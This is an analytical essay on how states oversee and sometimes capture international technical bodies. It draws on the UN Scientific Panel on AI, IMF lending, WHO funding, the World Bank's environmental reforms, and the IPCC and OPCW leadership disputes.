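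Stone tested the argument on IMF programmes from 1992 to 2002. Countries that mattered to the United States, as measured by factors such as the American aid they received, got lighter conditions when they were in serious trouble. Such data cannot directly show whether American officials intervened. A country that matters to the United States may also matter to the world economy, in which case lenient terms could be sound policy.

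In 2006, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker published a study of aid to countries on the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's fifteen seats are held for two-year terms, so Kuziemko and Werker could compare the same country before, during and after its term. While a country held a seat, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%. The increase was larger in years when the Council had important decisions to make, and it disappeared soon after the country left. The extra UN money seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

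Joining the Council does not make a country's children needier, so this shift in aid departed from UNICEF's purpose. The evidence that the United States caused the shift is indirect but fairly good, because the timing and the choice of agency both fit that explanation.

Stone's account complicates the definition of capture, because American influence may be part of an unwritten contract if the other members accept it in return for American participation. That defence works better for IMF loans than for an AI inspectorate. A borrower can still use a loan that came with political favours, but a clean inspection report is of little use to other states if they suspect that the inspected state could soften it.

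### Industry's hold on technical knowledge

A company can influence a technical body's findings by controlling the information it receives, even if nobody on the body's staff favours the company. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on a model, sees dangerous behaviour in four of them, and shares only the other 16. An honest panel will report no dangerous behaviour. The panel could suspect that results were missing if it knew the developer had run 20 tests, but the developer may withhold that number too.

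AI bodies are exposed to capture by companies because testers depend on them for access to models. Published research is not a full substitute for that access. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial applications over studies of how AI affects society. Even a panel that summarises this research fairly will reproduce its gaps.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a 2026 attempt to catalogue the industry's methods. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were influencing how people think and talk about AI, and breaking laws on matters such as privacy and copyright or interpreting them in contentious ways. The researchers also found former policymakers who had gone to work for AI companies.

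The list shows what to look for, but the count does not measure how common capture is. Journalists write about influence when they suspect it, so 100 articles on the subject will contain many examples. Most of these mechanisms are also ways of trying to influence a decision, and they may fail.

Reiss (2014) objects to calling every close relationship between regulator and industry "capture", because the word condemns the relationship in advance and hides its benefits. An AI panel, for example, could make basic mistakes if none of its members had recently trained a large model. Reiss's point is a good reason not to treat contact as proof of capture, but it does not address the case of the developer who withholds four tests.

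### Earmarked money

Donors can also shift a body's priorities by earmarking what they give. Suppose a body has a budget of 100 and would choose to spend 50 on AI safety and 50 on AI and jobs. If donors earmark 40 for safety, nothing changes, because the body adds 10 from its unrestricted funds and still spends 50 on jobs. If they earmark 70, it has only 30 left for jobs. Earmarks for a topic distort the body's priorities only by the amount that exceeds what it would have spent on that topic anyway.

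Without those donors, however, the body would have had a budget of only 30 and spent 15 on each topic. Their money has shifted its priorities but has also doubled its work on jobs. This resembles weak capture, since the result is worse than if the donors had given the same money without conditions, but better than if they had given nothing.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had this problem for decades. Members' dues covered 16% of its approved budget for 2020 and 2021, and most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, largely earmarked. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in stages until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. For 2026–27 they approved a further 20% rise, so dues should cover about a third of the $4.2 billion core budget. That share is not directly comparable with the earlier 16%, because the core budget leaves out items such as emergency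 appeals. Members also cut the core budget by about a fifth from the original proposal, partly because the United States was leaving, and this cut raised the share covered by dues.

In a 2008 *Lancet* paper, David Stuckler and colleagues compared the WHO's budgets with the burden of disease. In 2006–07 the organisation allocated 87% of its funds to infectious diseases and 12% to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which already caused more than half of the world's deaths. A larger share of voluntary contributions than of member states' dues went to infectious diseases.

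A signed agreement sets out the conditions of an earmark, so it is easy to prove that the donor acted, but harder to show that spending moved away from the body's purpose. Infectious diseases cross borders and many are cheap to prevent, so an international organisation might reasonably spend more on them than their share of deaths. The difference between how dues and voluntary money were spent is better evidence, because both funded the same organisation in the same years.

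### A shared outlook

People who trained together may agree so closely that none of them notices what they have left out. In a 2014 article, *Playing Favorites*, Stephen Nelson studied how shared beliefs affected lending at the IMF. He used the education and careers of top economic officials in borrowing countries to judge whether they shared the free-market outlook of the Fund's staff, then compared the loans their countries received between 1980 and 2000. Governments with more like-minded officials got larger loans with fewer conditions, and the Fund more often excused them when they missed a target.

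Nelson and Stone offer rival explanations for some of the same leniency, since a government friendly to the United States may also appoint economists with American degrees. Both explanations may be correct, but they call for different remedies, because a rule against political interference would not stop staff from trusting people who think as they do.

This route fits the definition of capture least well. Nelson's like-minded officials did not have to plan anything. In his chapter on "cultural capture" in Carpenter and Moss's volume, James Kwak argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An industry can cultivate those ties on purpose, but a profession seldom acts as a single body.

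The conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024), the UN's climate panel, distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. Someone has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from what a report contains. The policy treats a strongly held view from which its holder gains nothing as bias, and the remedy is to choose authors with different perspectives. This seems the right way to handle bias in most cases. Bias becomes capture only if one group keeps the others out for long enough to change the results.

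### The UN Panel's members and their employers

States negotiating the UN Panel disagreed about how much governments should influence it, but according to Oweke they widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. He doubts that they succeeded, because four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people who lead research or laboratories at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the chief scientist of Salesforce. Another member co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer.

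How much influence four people have depends on how the Panel decides. In a majority vote of 40, their votes would rarely change the result. The United Nations report of July 2026 instead represents a "broad consensus", which could let a few determined members delay a sentence. They could also influence colleagues by telling them what is normal in the industry.

The report warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, which does not suggest a panel working for the industry. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* records co-chair Yoshua Bengio complaining at the report's launch that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate how AI develops.

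In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) replies that such criticism can still help the industry, because warnings about extremely powerful AI work as free advertising. That may be true, but if praise and alarm both count as serving the companies, almost nothing the Panel could publish would be evidence against the charge that it serves them. It would be fairer to test whether the Panel treats its members' employers more gently than their competitors. Its September brief cannot settle this, because the brief was mainly about OpenAI, which employs none of the members.

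The blog flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* objects that the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, rest on three references. Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is a Mozilla post whose author took part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model. More generally, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers, without explaining how it corrects for this.

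This weakness shows how industry's control over knowledge could lead to capture, but it does not show that capture has happened. Few people outside Anthropic and its partners had access to the model when it was announced, so an independent panel might have cited the same pages.

### The Panel's donors

In the July report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden point out that the report does not give the amounts, distinguish money from in-kind help, or set out any conditions on the support. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. The researchers find it awkward that a body concerned about concentrated power relies on three rich governments and a fund with origins in technology wealth.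 But they write that "this is not evidence of capture", and they do not question the members' integrity.

The calculation about earmarks depends on amounts and conditions, which the list of donors omits. Donors who gave unrestricted money could not steer it towards a topic. Spain's money would hardly affect the findings either if it mainly paid for a meeting that Spain had offered to host. A grant for work on one particular risk would be more worrying, and the list does not rule one out.

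The Omidyar Network also took a small stake in Anthropic in about 2024, together with the Ford Foundation and another foundation, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. The Panel, which the Omidyar Network helps to fund, relied in its report on Anthropic's account of its own model. This overlap looks suspicious, but nothing made public shows that the Omidyar Network asked for anything, or that the Panel would have written something different without its money. The Omidyar Network has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå criticism of the network's role.

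On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel's first brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's published account is more reassuring. Its *FAQ* says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The June draft resolution (United Nations, 2025) had only encouraged candidates to disclose such interests.

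These positions are compatible, since a member may disclose a conflict and still have it. But keeping the secretariat out of the science does not address ties between scientists and donors. An acknowledged conflict means that someone had an interest that could affect their judgement. To establish capture, a critic would have to identify a finding that changed and show that a donor or company caused the change. The reported ties make that worth investigating.

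### The Russian nominee and the choice of emphasis

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's representative said that the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", and that these links raised serious concerns about a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine could not reject just one expert because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together.

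The UN's list of members supports part of this. Andrei Neznamov is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, and he chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. He heads a unit, which is a smaller job than managing the bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has its own reasons to object, but his affiliation is real.

According to the United Nations report, each member has promised not to take instructions from any government. The promise rules out following orders, but it cannot stop company employees from considering what their employers might think, or members with official ties from considering what their governments might think. The Japanese member, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the donors. If official ties disqualified members, the Panel would lose some of the people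 who know most about how governments use AI. No public evidence shows that members in either group have changed a finding for an employer or a government.

Other critics see the influence of a shared outlook in the Panel's work. Tucker and colleagues write that the July report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members, and covers the harms of existing systems less thoroughly. They object to the Panel's method because it did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' research interests.

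Salvaggio sees this outlook in the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio attributes the difference to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect.

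His own comparison suggests that the Panel may instead have followed a trend among people who write AI policy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, before the Panel existed, and the EU's AI Act restored only the reference to design. Such a trend would still reflect a shared outlook, but one too widespread for a co-chair to have imposed.

In the September brief, Tucker and colleagues object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which blame one piece of software for breaking another. But the brief's note on wording attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about how companies train, test and deploy them.

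Most Panel members work in computer science or AI, but the Panel also includes a journalist, a philosopher, a physician and a specialist in children's rights. Such a mix is the proper safeguard against bias, by the climate panel's reasoning. Whether it works depends on who drafts the text, so a good check would be to give the same evidence to a group with a different mix of members and compare what the two groups put first.

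### How other bodies disclose interests

Scientific bodies differ in how much they publicly disclose about their members' interests. The first two rows of the table below rely on a comparison by the Umeå researchers.

| Body | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | A searchable database with each member's declaration |
| World Health Organization | Members' interests, before meetings and reports |
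| Climate panel | Nothing about individuals, unless an author stays on despite an unresolved conflict |
| UN Panel | Employers and the names of donors, but no individual declarations in the July 2026 report |

The IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest forms confidential, but it has a detailed procedure for acting on them. It asks authors about employment, consulting, research support, investments and patents before they start work, and they must report any changes every year. Someone with a conflict can sell the investment or withdraw from the relevant discussions. If neither solves the problem, the person must leave, unless they are an author who can make a unique contribution and the IPCC can manage the conflict. A committee must then disclose the conflict publicly and explain its decision. The committee consists mostly of senior IPCC officials, with two outside legal experts, so outsiders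 have to trust its judgement in the other cases.

Under these rules, the UN Panel members who work for technology companies would have to declare their jobs and might have to stay out of discussions about their employers. The rules cover only current interests, so the Chinese member who founded Alibaba Cloud and now runs a research laboratory would not have to declare his former role, but he would have to declare any significant shares he still held.

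The UN Panel could have avoided some of these cases by excluding people with such jobs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a core committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three people with industry ties in each working group. This would have kept some industry knowledge in the discussion while leaving the final text to others. It would also have excluded some people from countries where most AI experts work for the state or a large company.

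Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish a full declaration for every member and to set up a standing committee that can require members to withdraw. This would combine the European agency's openness with the climate panel's power to act, and seems proportionate for 40 people whose employers are already public. These measures would not reveal what donors expect, so the researchers also want the amount and conditions of each gift disclosed. They would prefer donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular report. A large donor could still threaten to leave the pool, but the threat would matter less if the Panel had many donors or a guaranteed share of the UN's regular budget.

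## The controls that states keep

Disclosure rules protect a technical body from outsiders. States also keep controls of their own to prevent or correct slack. Hawkins and colleagues sort these into screening, monitoring and sanctioning, while Nielson and Tierney list staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts. The table lists the main controls in the order states can use them.

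| Control | Main cost | Who can trigger it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | The agent uses less of what it knows | The states that must agree on the mandate | Something happens that nobody foresaw |
| Choosing staff | Loyal candidates may be less able | Whoever nominates and votes | Candidates hide their views or change them |
| Short terms of office | Less experience and independence | The founders, in the mandate | The officeholder does not want another term |
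| Routine inspection | Staff time on both sides | Usually a majority, or an audit office | Inspectors cannot judge the work |
| Complaints | Little until someone complains | Anyone with the right to complain | The people harmed do not know it |
| A rival body | Paying twice | Any states with the money | Both bodies rely on the same information |
| Budget cut | Less of the work states want | A majority, or one large payer | Other donors fill the gap |
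| Refusing another term | Very little | The electing majority, or a state with a veto | The successor thinks the same way |
| Dismissal | Damages, and more cautious successors | A majority, often a large one | The dispute was not about the person |
| New mandate | Long negotiations | The states that must agree on the new text | States want different changes |
| Leaving | The leaver's vote and its access to services | Any single state | The body carries on without it |

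A single state can leave a technical body, withhold its funding or help fund a rival. It usually needs the support of other states to use other controls, so a formally strong control may be useless to a government that cannot find allies.

### Before the work starts

Hawkins and colleagues treat detailed rules as the alternative to discretion. Such rules suit work that changes slowly. Suppose states tell an AI inspectorate to visit every data centre that uses more than 100 megawatts. They can easily check whether it has done so, but a developer can avoid inspection by splitting its work between two sites of 60 megawatts each. If states instead tell the inspectorate to visit any site where it suspects a very large training run, it can inspect both sites, but states will struggle to tell whether its suspicions are reasonable.

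States can also choose people they trust, and the comparison of UN institutions found much less slack where states controlled hiring. But governments may use the same power to place their own people. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997, said that from the start he had to resist political pressure so that he could pick his team on competence.

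Terms of office give states a regular chance to reconsider an appointment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general serves four years and may serve one further term. A director-general who wants a second term has a reason to keep states content until they grant it. In May 2000, a year before Bustani's first term ended, the OPCW's members renewed it by acclamation, giving up their easiest means of control over him until 2005.

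### Police patrols and fire alarms

States need to find out what the agent is doing during the work. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 article on the US Congress by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways to do this. In police-patrol oversight, the principal looks for problems itself, for example by auditing a sample of an agency's work. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let affected people complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because other people do most of the watching. A legislature that carries out few inspections may therefore still be exercising control.

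A patrol does not have to check everything. If the testing institute that was supposed to use native speakers for twelve languages secretly used translation software for three of them, it would save 10 days of work. If the governments caught it, they would make it redo the whole job, which would take 30 days.

| Languages checked at random | Chance of catching the institute | Expected cost of cheating, in days |
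|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 45% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 75% | 22.4 |

Checking two languages is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But if the institute, when caught, only had to spend 10 days redoing the three languages properly, it would have nothing to lose by trying, however many languages the governments checked.

Patrols are also harder to fund when there are many principals. If a check costs 10 and is worth 2 to each of twenty states, it is worth 40 to them in total, but no state will pay for it alone and each would prefer that another did. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit partly solves this problem by giving member states a common inspector.

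The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a well-known fire alarm. The Bank's board created it in 1993 to hear complaints from people who believe that the Bank has harmed them by breaking its own rules. The first complaint concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. Villagers near a dam have information that would be valuable to board members in Washington. The alarm works less well if the villagers have never heard of the Panel or fear that their own government will retaliate against people who complain.

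States can also learn about one agent by setting up another. With a second laboratory, they can compare results, and the threat of moving work to a competitor may improve both laboratories. However, agents that compete for the same donors may tell those donors what they want to hear.

### Environmental reform at the World Bank

The Inspection Panel was part of a longer attempt to change what the World Bank did. In the 1980s, a highway that the Bank helped finance opened the Brazilian state of Rondônia to settlers, who cleared large areas of rainforest and brought diseases that killed indigenous people.

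The World Bank fell out of line with some of its principals because their demands changed, not because it had escaped their control. BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims* quotes Nielson as saying that for a long time the Bank was "just doing what its member governments demanded", which was mostly dams, roads and sewers. Then some of those governments, above all the United States, began to want something else.

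The US Congress used several controls to persuade the Bank to change. The bluntest was funding, which congressional leaders threatened in 1985 and 1992 to withdraw. Congress also controlled its own agent on the Bank's board, the US director. *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies* (Sanford and Fletcher, 1998) describes a 1989 law, the Pelosi Amendment, that required US directors at the development banks to abstain or vote against projects with serious environmental effects unless the bank had released an assessment well in advance. The United States could not defeat a loan by itself, but staff who wanted its vote now had a reason to publish early. The drawback was that US directors lost some freedom to bargain.

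Nielson and Tierney tested whether such pressure worked. They sorted the Bank's loans from 1980 to 2000 into traditional, agricultural, financial, social and environmental lending. Traditional loans made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998 social and environmental projects had become the most common types, and environmental projects later reached 17% of the total. The mix changed slowly but significantly after each of the two funding threats.

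Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, criticised the study's methods and data and questioned whether its model was new, but agreed that principal-agent theory could help explain why organisations fall short of their mandates. In another article that year, Gutner blamed much of the Bank's poor environmental record on the states, because they had given it conflicting tasks. If staff must lend quickly and also assess every forest carefully, they will fail at one of the two, whatever sanctions they face. Nielson and Tierney (2005), in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, defended their contribution and pointed out that Gutner still considered the theory the most promising approach to international organisations.

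The disagreement continued after that exchange. Buchanan (2018) cites some, including Nielson and Tierney, who think the Bank made extensive efforts to build environmental concerns into its projects, and others who think it applied its safeguards inconsistently or used them as "greenwashing".

Part of the dispute is about what a loan category can measure. If the Bank adds a small wetland scheme to a large irrigation project and calls the whole thing environmental, the figures improve even though the river may be no better off. Nielson's stronger point is that the Bank also lent less for damaging kinds of projects, which is harder to achieve by relabelling. The timing is less convincing, because the second threat came in 1992, the year of the Rio Earth Summit, when governments and borrowers all over the world were taking up environmental policy. The study gives good reason to believe that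 threats to funding helped change what the Bank paid for, but much weaker evidence that the remaining dams and roads became less harmful.

### Refusing another term: Robert Watson

A state that dislikes an officeholder can wait for the term to end and then oppose reappointment. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported him.

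Robert Watson, chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), lost his post in 2002 under a different voting rule. He was a prominent advocate of the view that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet. The US government decided not to renominate him. It declared its support for Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, in *U.S. Announces Nomination of Dr. Susan Solomon as Co-Chair* (U.S. Department of State, 2002). According to Giles (2002), Pachauri's was the only nomination to arrive by the March deadline, but the secretariat said there was no clear procedure and it might accept more nominations. Other industrialised countries then nominated Watson.

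Three candidates stood in a secret ballot, decided by a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the official record (IPCC 2003). Pachauri won with 76 votes to Watson's 49, and José Goldemberg of Brazil received 7.

Environmental groups blamed the oil industry for Watson's removal. CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel* reports that ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo in February 2001 asking, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" The head of the US delegation denied that any campaign had mattered and said it was time to give a developing country a chance. IPCC delegates gave other motives in Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). They thought the vote helped relations with India and, most importantly, that a panel without an American chair would have less influence in US politics.

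The US government later did what the memo shows the company wanted, but it could not have removed Watson on its own. At least ten of Pachauri's 76 supporters would have had to vote differently to deny him a majority. Many developing countries wanted a chair from a developing country, and they rejected a British proposal that the two men share the post. The US endorsement may have won Pachauri some votes, but this is impossible to check because the ballot was secret.

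If the aim was a quieter panel, replacing Watson with Pachauri failed. Soon after his election, Pachauri said the world needed to go "far beyond" the cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the Bush administration had rejected. During his first term the IPCC published its fourth assessment and shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, and members re-elected him in 2008, as Down To Earth's *Continuity at IPCC* records. Replacing the chair had little effect on the findings because hundreds of scientists write the reports and governments approve the summaries line by line. If the delegates were right that Washington mainly wanted less attention at home, the vote may have been more successful, but nobody can observe how much attention Watson would have attracted had he stayed.

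### Dismissal: José Bustani

The United States had supported Bustani's re-election as head of the OPCW in 2000, but Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* that by January 2002 it was seeking his removal. It first worked quietly through Brazil, then asked him to resign. When he refused, it proposed a motion of no confidence.

The US government said that Bustani had managed the budget so badly that the OPCW could carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. It also accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him, and of offering his inspectors for work in Iraq against members' wishes. In a speech to member states, *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) said that on 5 April Bustani had written to every member that he would give no special treatment to large contributors,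 and that on the same day he had privately offered to let the United States choose his next deputy.

Bustani blamed the missed inspections on years of underfunding. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said that the external auditor had approved his accounts and that his accusers had refused an independent inquiry. He said he had sought Iraq's membership because states had told him to bring every country into the convention "without exception". He also said one member had once tried to make him hand over copies of every inspection report.

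Some of these charges would amount to slack if they were true, most clearly the charge of punitive inspections. Seeking Iraq's membership was part of Bustani's job, but it was inconvenient for a government considering an invasion, because membership would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country. The private offer weakens his claim to have acted on principle, though he made the offer when he was about to lose his post.

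The result depended heavily on how each body counted abstentions:

| | Executive Council, 21 March | Conference of all members, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| For removal | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Rule | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Two-thirds of members voting for or against |
| Outcome | Motion failed | Bustani dismissed |

The motion failed in the Council with the support of 41% of the members, but passed in the Conference with the support of 48 of the 145 members, or 33%. A government that did not want to defend Bustani or offend the United States could abstain in either vote, but abstaining worked against the motion only in the Council.

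Money may have influenced the vote. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues. Bustani put the unpaid part at six million euros and asked delegates whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap".

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his removal was a political decision and that the judges could not review it. The judges rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. They held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons. They also found the stated reason for his removal, a lack of confidence,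 extremely vague.

The judges reasoned that heads of organisations serve fixed terms partly to protect their independence. If states could end those terms whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had put a defence to an independent and impartial body. The judges set the decision aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and they awarded him his salary up to May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs.

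The ruling limits states' power to dismiss an official more than their power to revoke delegated authority. They can still let a term run out, prove misconduct or change the treaty. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, points out that the head of an international organisation is a political officeholder as well as an employee. The Administrative Tribunal protected the dismissed head's rights as an employee but could do little about the political office, because states had found a successor long before it ruled.

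The sanction worked for the United States. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that members took steps in October 2002 to ease the OPCW's financial problems. The organisation suffered most of the harm, since it had to pay the damages and its later heads knew what had happened to the first. Mahley had assured members that the United States did not mean to create a precedent, but the threat could set one regardless.

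### Cutting money, rewriting the mandate and leaving

States can easily cut an agency's budget, but it is hard to use the cut to correct a particular failing. In 1993 inspectors reported that the WHO was falling short in its work on local health systems. Heldt and colleagues recount that members froze its regular budget and major donors cut their contributions. The cuts may have pushed managers to reform, but an agency with less money is also likely to do less for local health systems. At the OPCW, states could not agree whether bad management had caused the shortage of money or the shortage had made management look bad.

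A state may punish an agent that cannot give it what it wants, as the United States did with UNESCO. US law forbids paying UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, so the United States stopped its contributions when UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in 2011. The secretariat could not reverse the members' decision, and Palestine remained a member. The United States lost its vote in 2013 for not paying, left at the end of 2018, and rejoined in 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026, giving Palestine's membership as one of its reasons.

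States can also rewrite the mandate. After evidence emerged that US intelligence had used the UN inspectorate in Iraq, UNSCOM, as cover, the Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with a new one whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. This addressed the underlying fault, which dismissing one person would not have done. But the inspectors had left Iraq a year earlier, and four Council members, including Russia, China and France, still abstained.

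A state can leave an international body without anyone else's agreement. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO. He accused it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform, charging the United States too much and bowing to political pressure from member states, a complaint that combined slack with capture. The withdrawal took effect a year later, with about $260 million in dues unpaid, according to the WHO. By then the WHO planned to cut more than a fifth of its jobs.

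In January 2026 Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 more organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. The list included the IPCC, the UN's climate convention and the International Renewable Energy Agency. Most of these exits are hard to describe as punishment for slack. The renewable energy agency, for example, was doing the work its founders had given it, but the US government no longer wanted that work done. The US had also once stopped wanting the World Bank to build roads through forests, but in that case it pressed for reform instead of leaving.

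A state that leaves gives up its vote. In the five-state example, with ideal standards of 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10, only a standard of 5 survives under simple majority. If the state at 10 leaves, a majority is then three of the remaining four states, and any standard from 3 to 5 survives. An agent that prefers low standards can move to 3, further from the departing state's ideal of 10. Threatening to leave can therefore be more useful than leaving, since the threat works only while the state still has something to withhold.

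The US government seems to have considered its influence when it stayed in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Officials said in January 2026 that they wanted more influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the ITU.

States can hardly leave some bodies. A UN member cannot resign from one of the UN's organs or programmes, so the January 2026 order defined leaving them as ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed. The same applies to the UN Panel, and a government that objects to it can do little alone except refuse to cooperate. Experts from that country would not have to leave, because they serve in a personal capacity. Something similar happened at the IPCC in 2025, when the US government stopped taking part and a group of American universities nominated US scientists as authors.

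### How control can destroy what states wanted

States delegate to a neutral inspectorate because others will believe its reports. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are breaking a treaty, and the inspectorate catches all of them. It issues 80 clean reports, all true. Now suppose a powerful state can get half of the damaging reports changed. There are then 90 clean reports, 10 of them false, so a country with a clean report has a one-in-nine chance of being a cheat. If the powerful state can change all the damaging reports, every country gets a clean one and readers learn nothing. The powerful state also loses, because nobody will believe a clean report about its allies, even a true one.

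If readers know that the state could have had the head of the inspectorate dismissed over an unwelcome finding, they will discount the welcome ones, even if the state never uses that power. The tribunal's concern for fixed terms made practical sense for this reason.

Tight control can also reduce what an agent learns. Aghion and Tirole showed that an agent who expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to put effort into finding good options. Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance* describes a dilemma for organisations whose field staff are hard to supervise, because staff may misuse freedom but cannot respond to what they see without it. Using ratings of more than 14,000 aid projects, Honig found that agencies under looser political control did relatively better in unpredictable places. Tight reporting does little harm to road building, which headquarters can easily measure,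 but it may lead staff who are helping a ministry to reform to spend their time on whatever headquarters can count.

States do not always use the powers they have. Jankauskas found that organisations with similar formal controls experienced them very differently, depending on how far member states trusted the staff. Using controls sparingly saves money and preserves independence, but it depends on trust that a new AI body has not had time to earn.

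The trade-off is less severe for controls over method. If a second laboratory retests an inspectorate's samples, the inspectorate has less freedom and its reports become more believable. Control becomes damaging when a state can use it to reward or punish a particular conclusion. By that standard, audits, published methods and complaints heard by an independent body are fairly safe. Budget threats, dismissal without stated reasons and renewal by a small group of powerful states are dangerous.

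### When states cannot judge the work

Scholars of Congress have long disagreed about whether oversight can work when the agent is the expert. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes the dispute. Some scholars assume that bureaucrats will use their knowledge to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating is the same as abdicating. Others point to how much oversight there is and assume that it is enough. Lupia and McCubbins instead ask when a legislator can learn from the person who raises the alarm.

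How much governments can learn from developers' complaints depends on what it costs to complain. Suppose a testing body is wrong about 10% of the AI models it fails. If every developer with a failed model complains, governments learn nothing from a complaint and will find a mistake in only one of every ten cases they reopen. Now suppose a developer must pay a large deposit to complain, and loses it if a new test confirms the result. If developers then complain about 90% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones, half of all complaints will be justified, and governments can learn this much without understanding the tests.

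This alarm does not catch dangerous models that pass, because their developers have no reason to complain and the public that might suffer cannot see the error. A testing body that heard only from developers would gradually become lenient. States could reward outside researchers who show that a model should have failed, but the researchers would need access to the model.

Another control that non-experts can use is comparing laboratories' verdicts. Suppose two laboratories each reach the wrong verdict on 10% of models, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 18% of models, which a minister can notice without technical training. When they agree, they will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if both laboratories rely on the same test results from the developer, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

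States can also test an agent with problems whose answers are already known. The OPCW tests the laboratories that analyse its samples this way. It sends them material to which it has secretly added particular chemicals, and approves only the laboratories that consistently find them. Governments could have specialists plant a flaw in an AI model and see whether a testing institute finds it. They would need experts to prepare the test, but could read the result without them. The method fails if the institute recognises the planted cases and takes more care over them than over its ordinary work.

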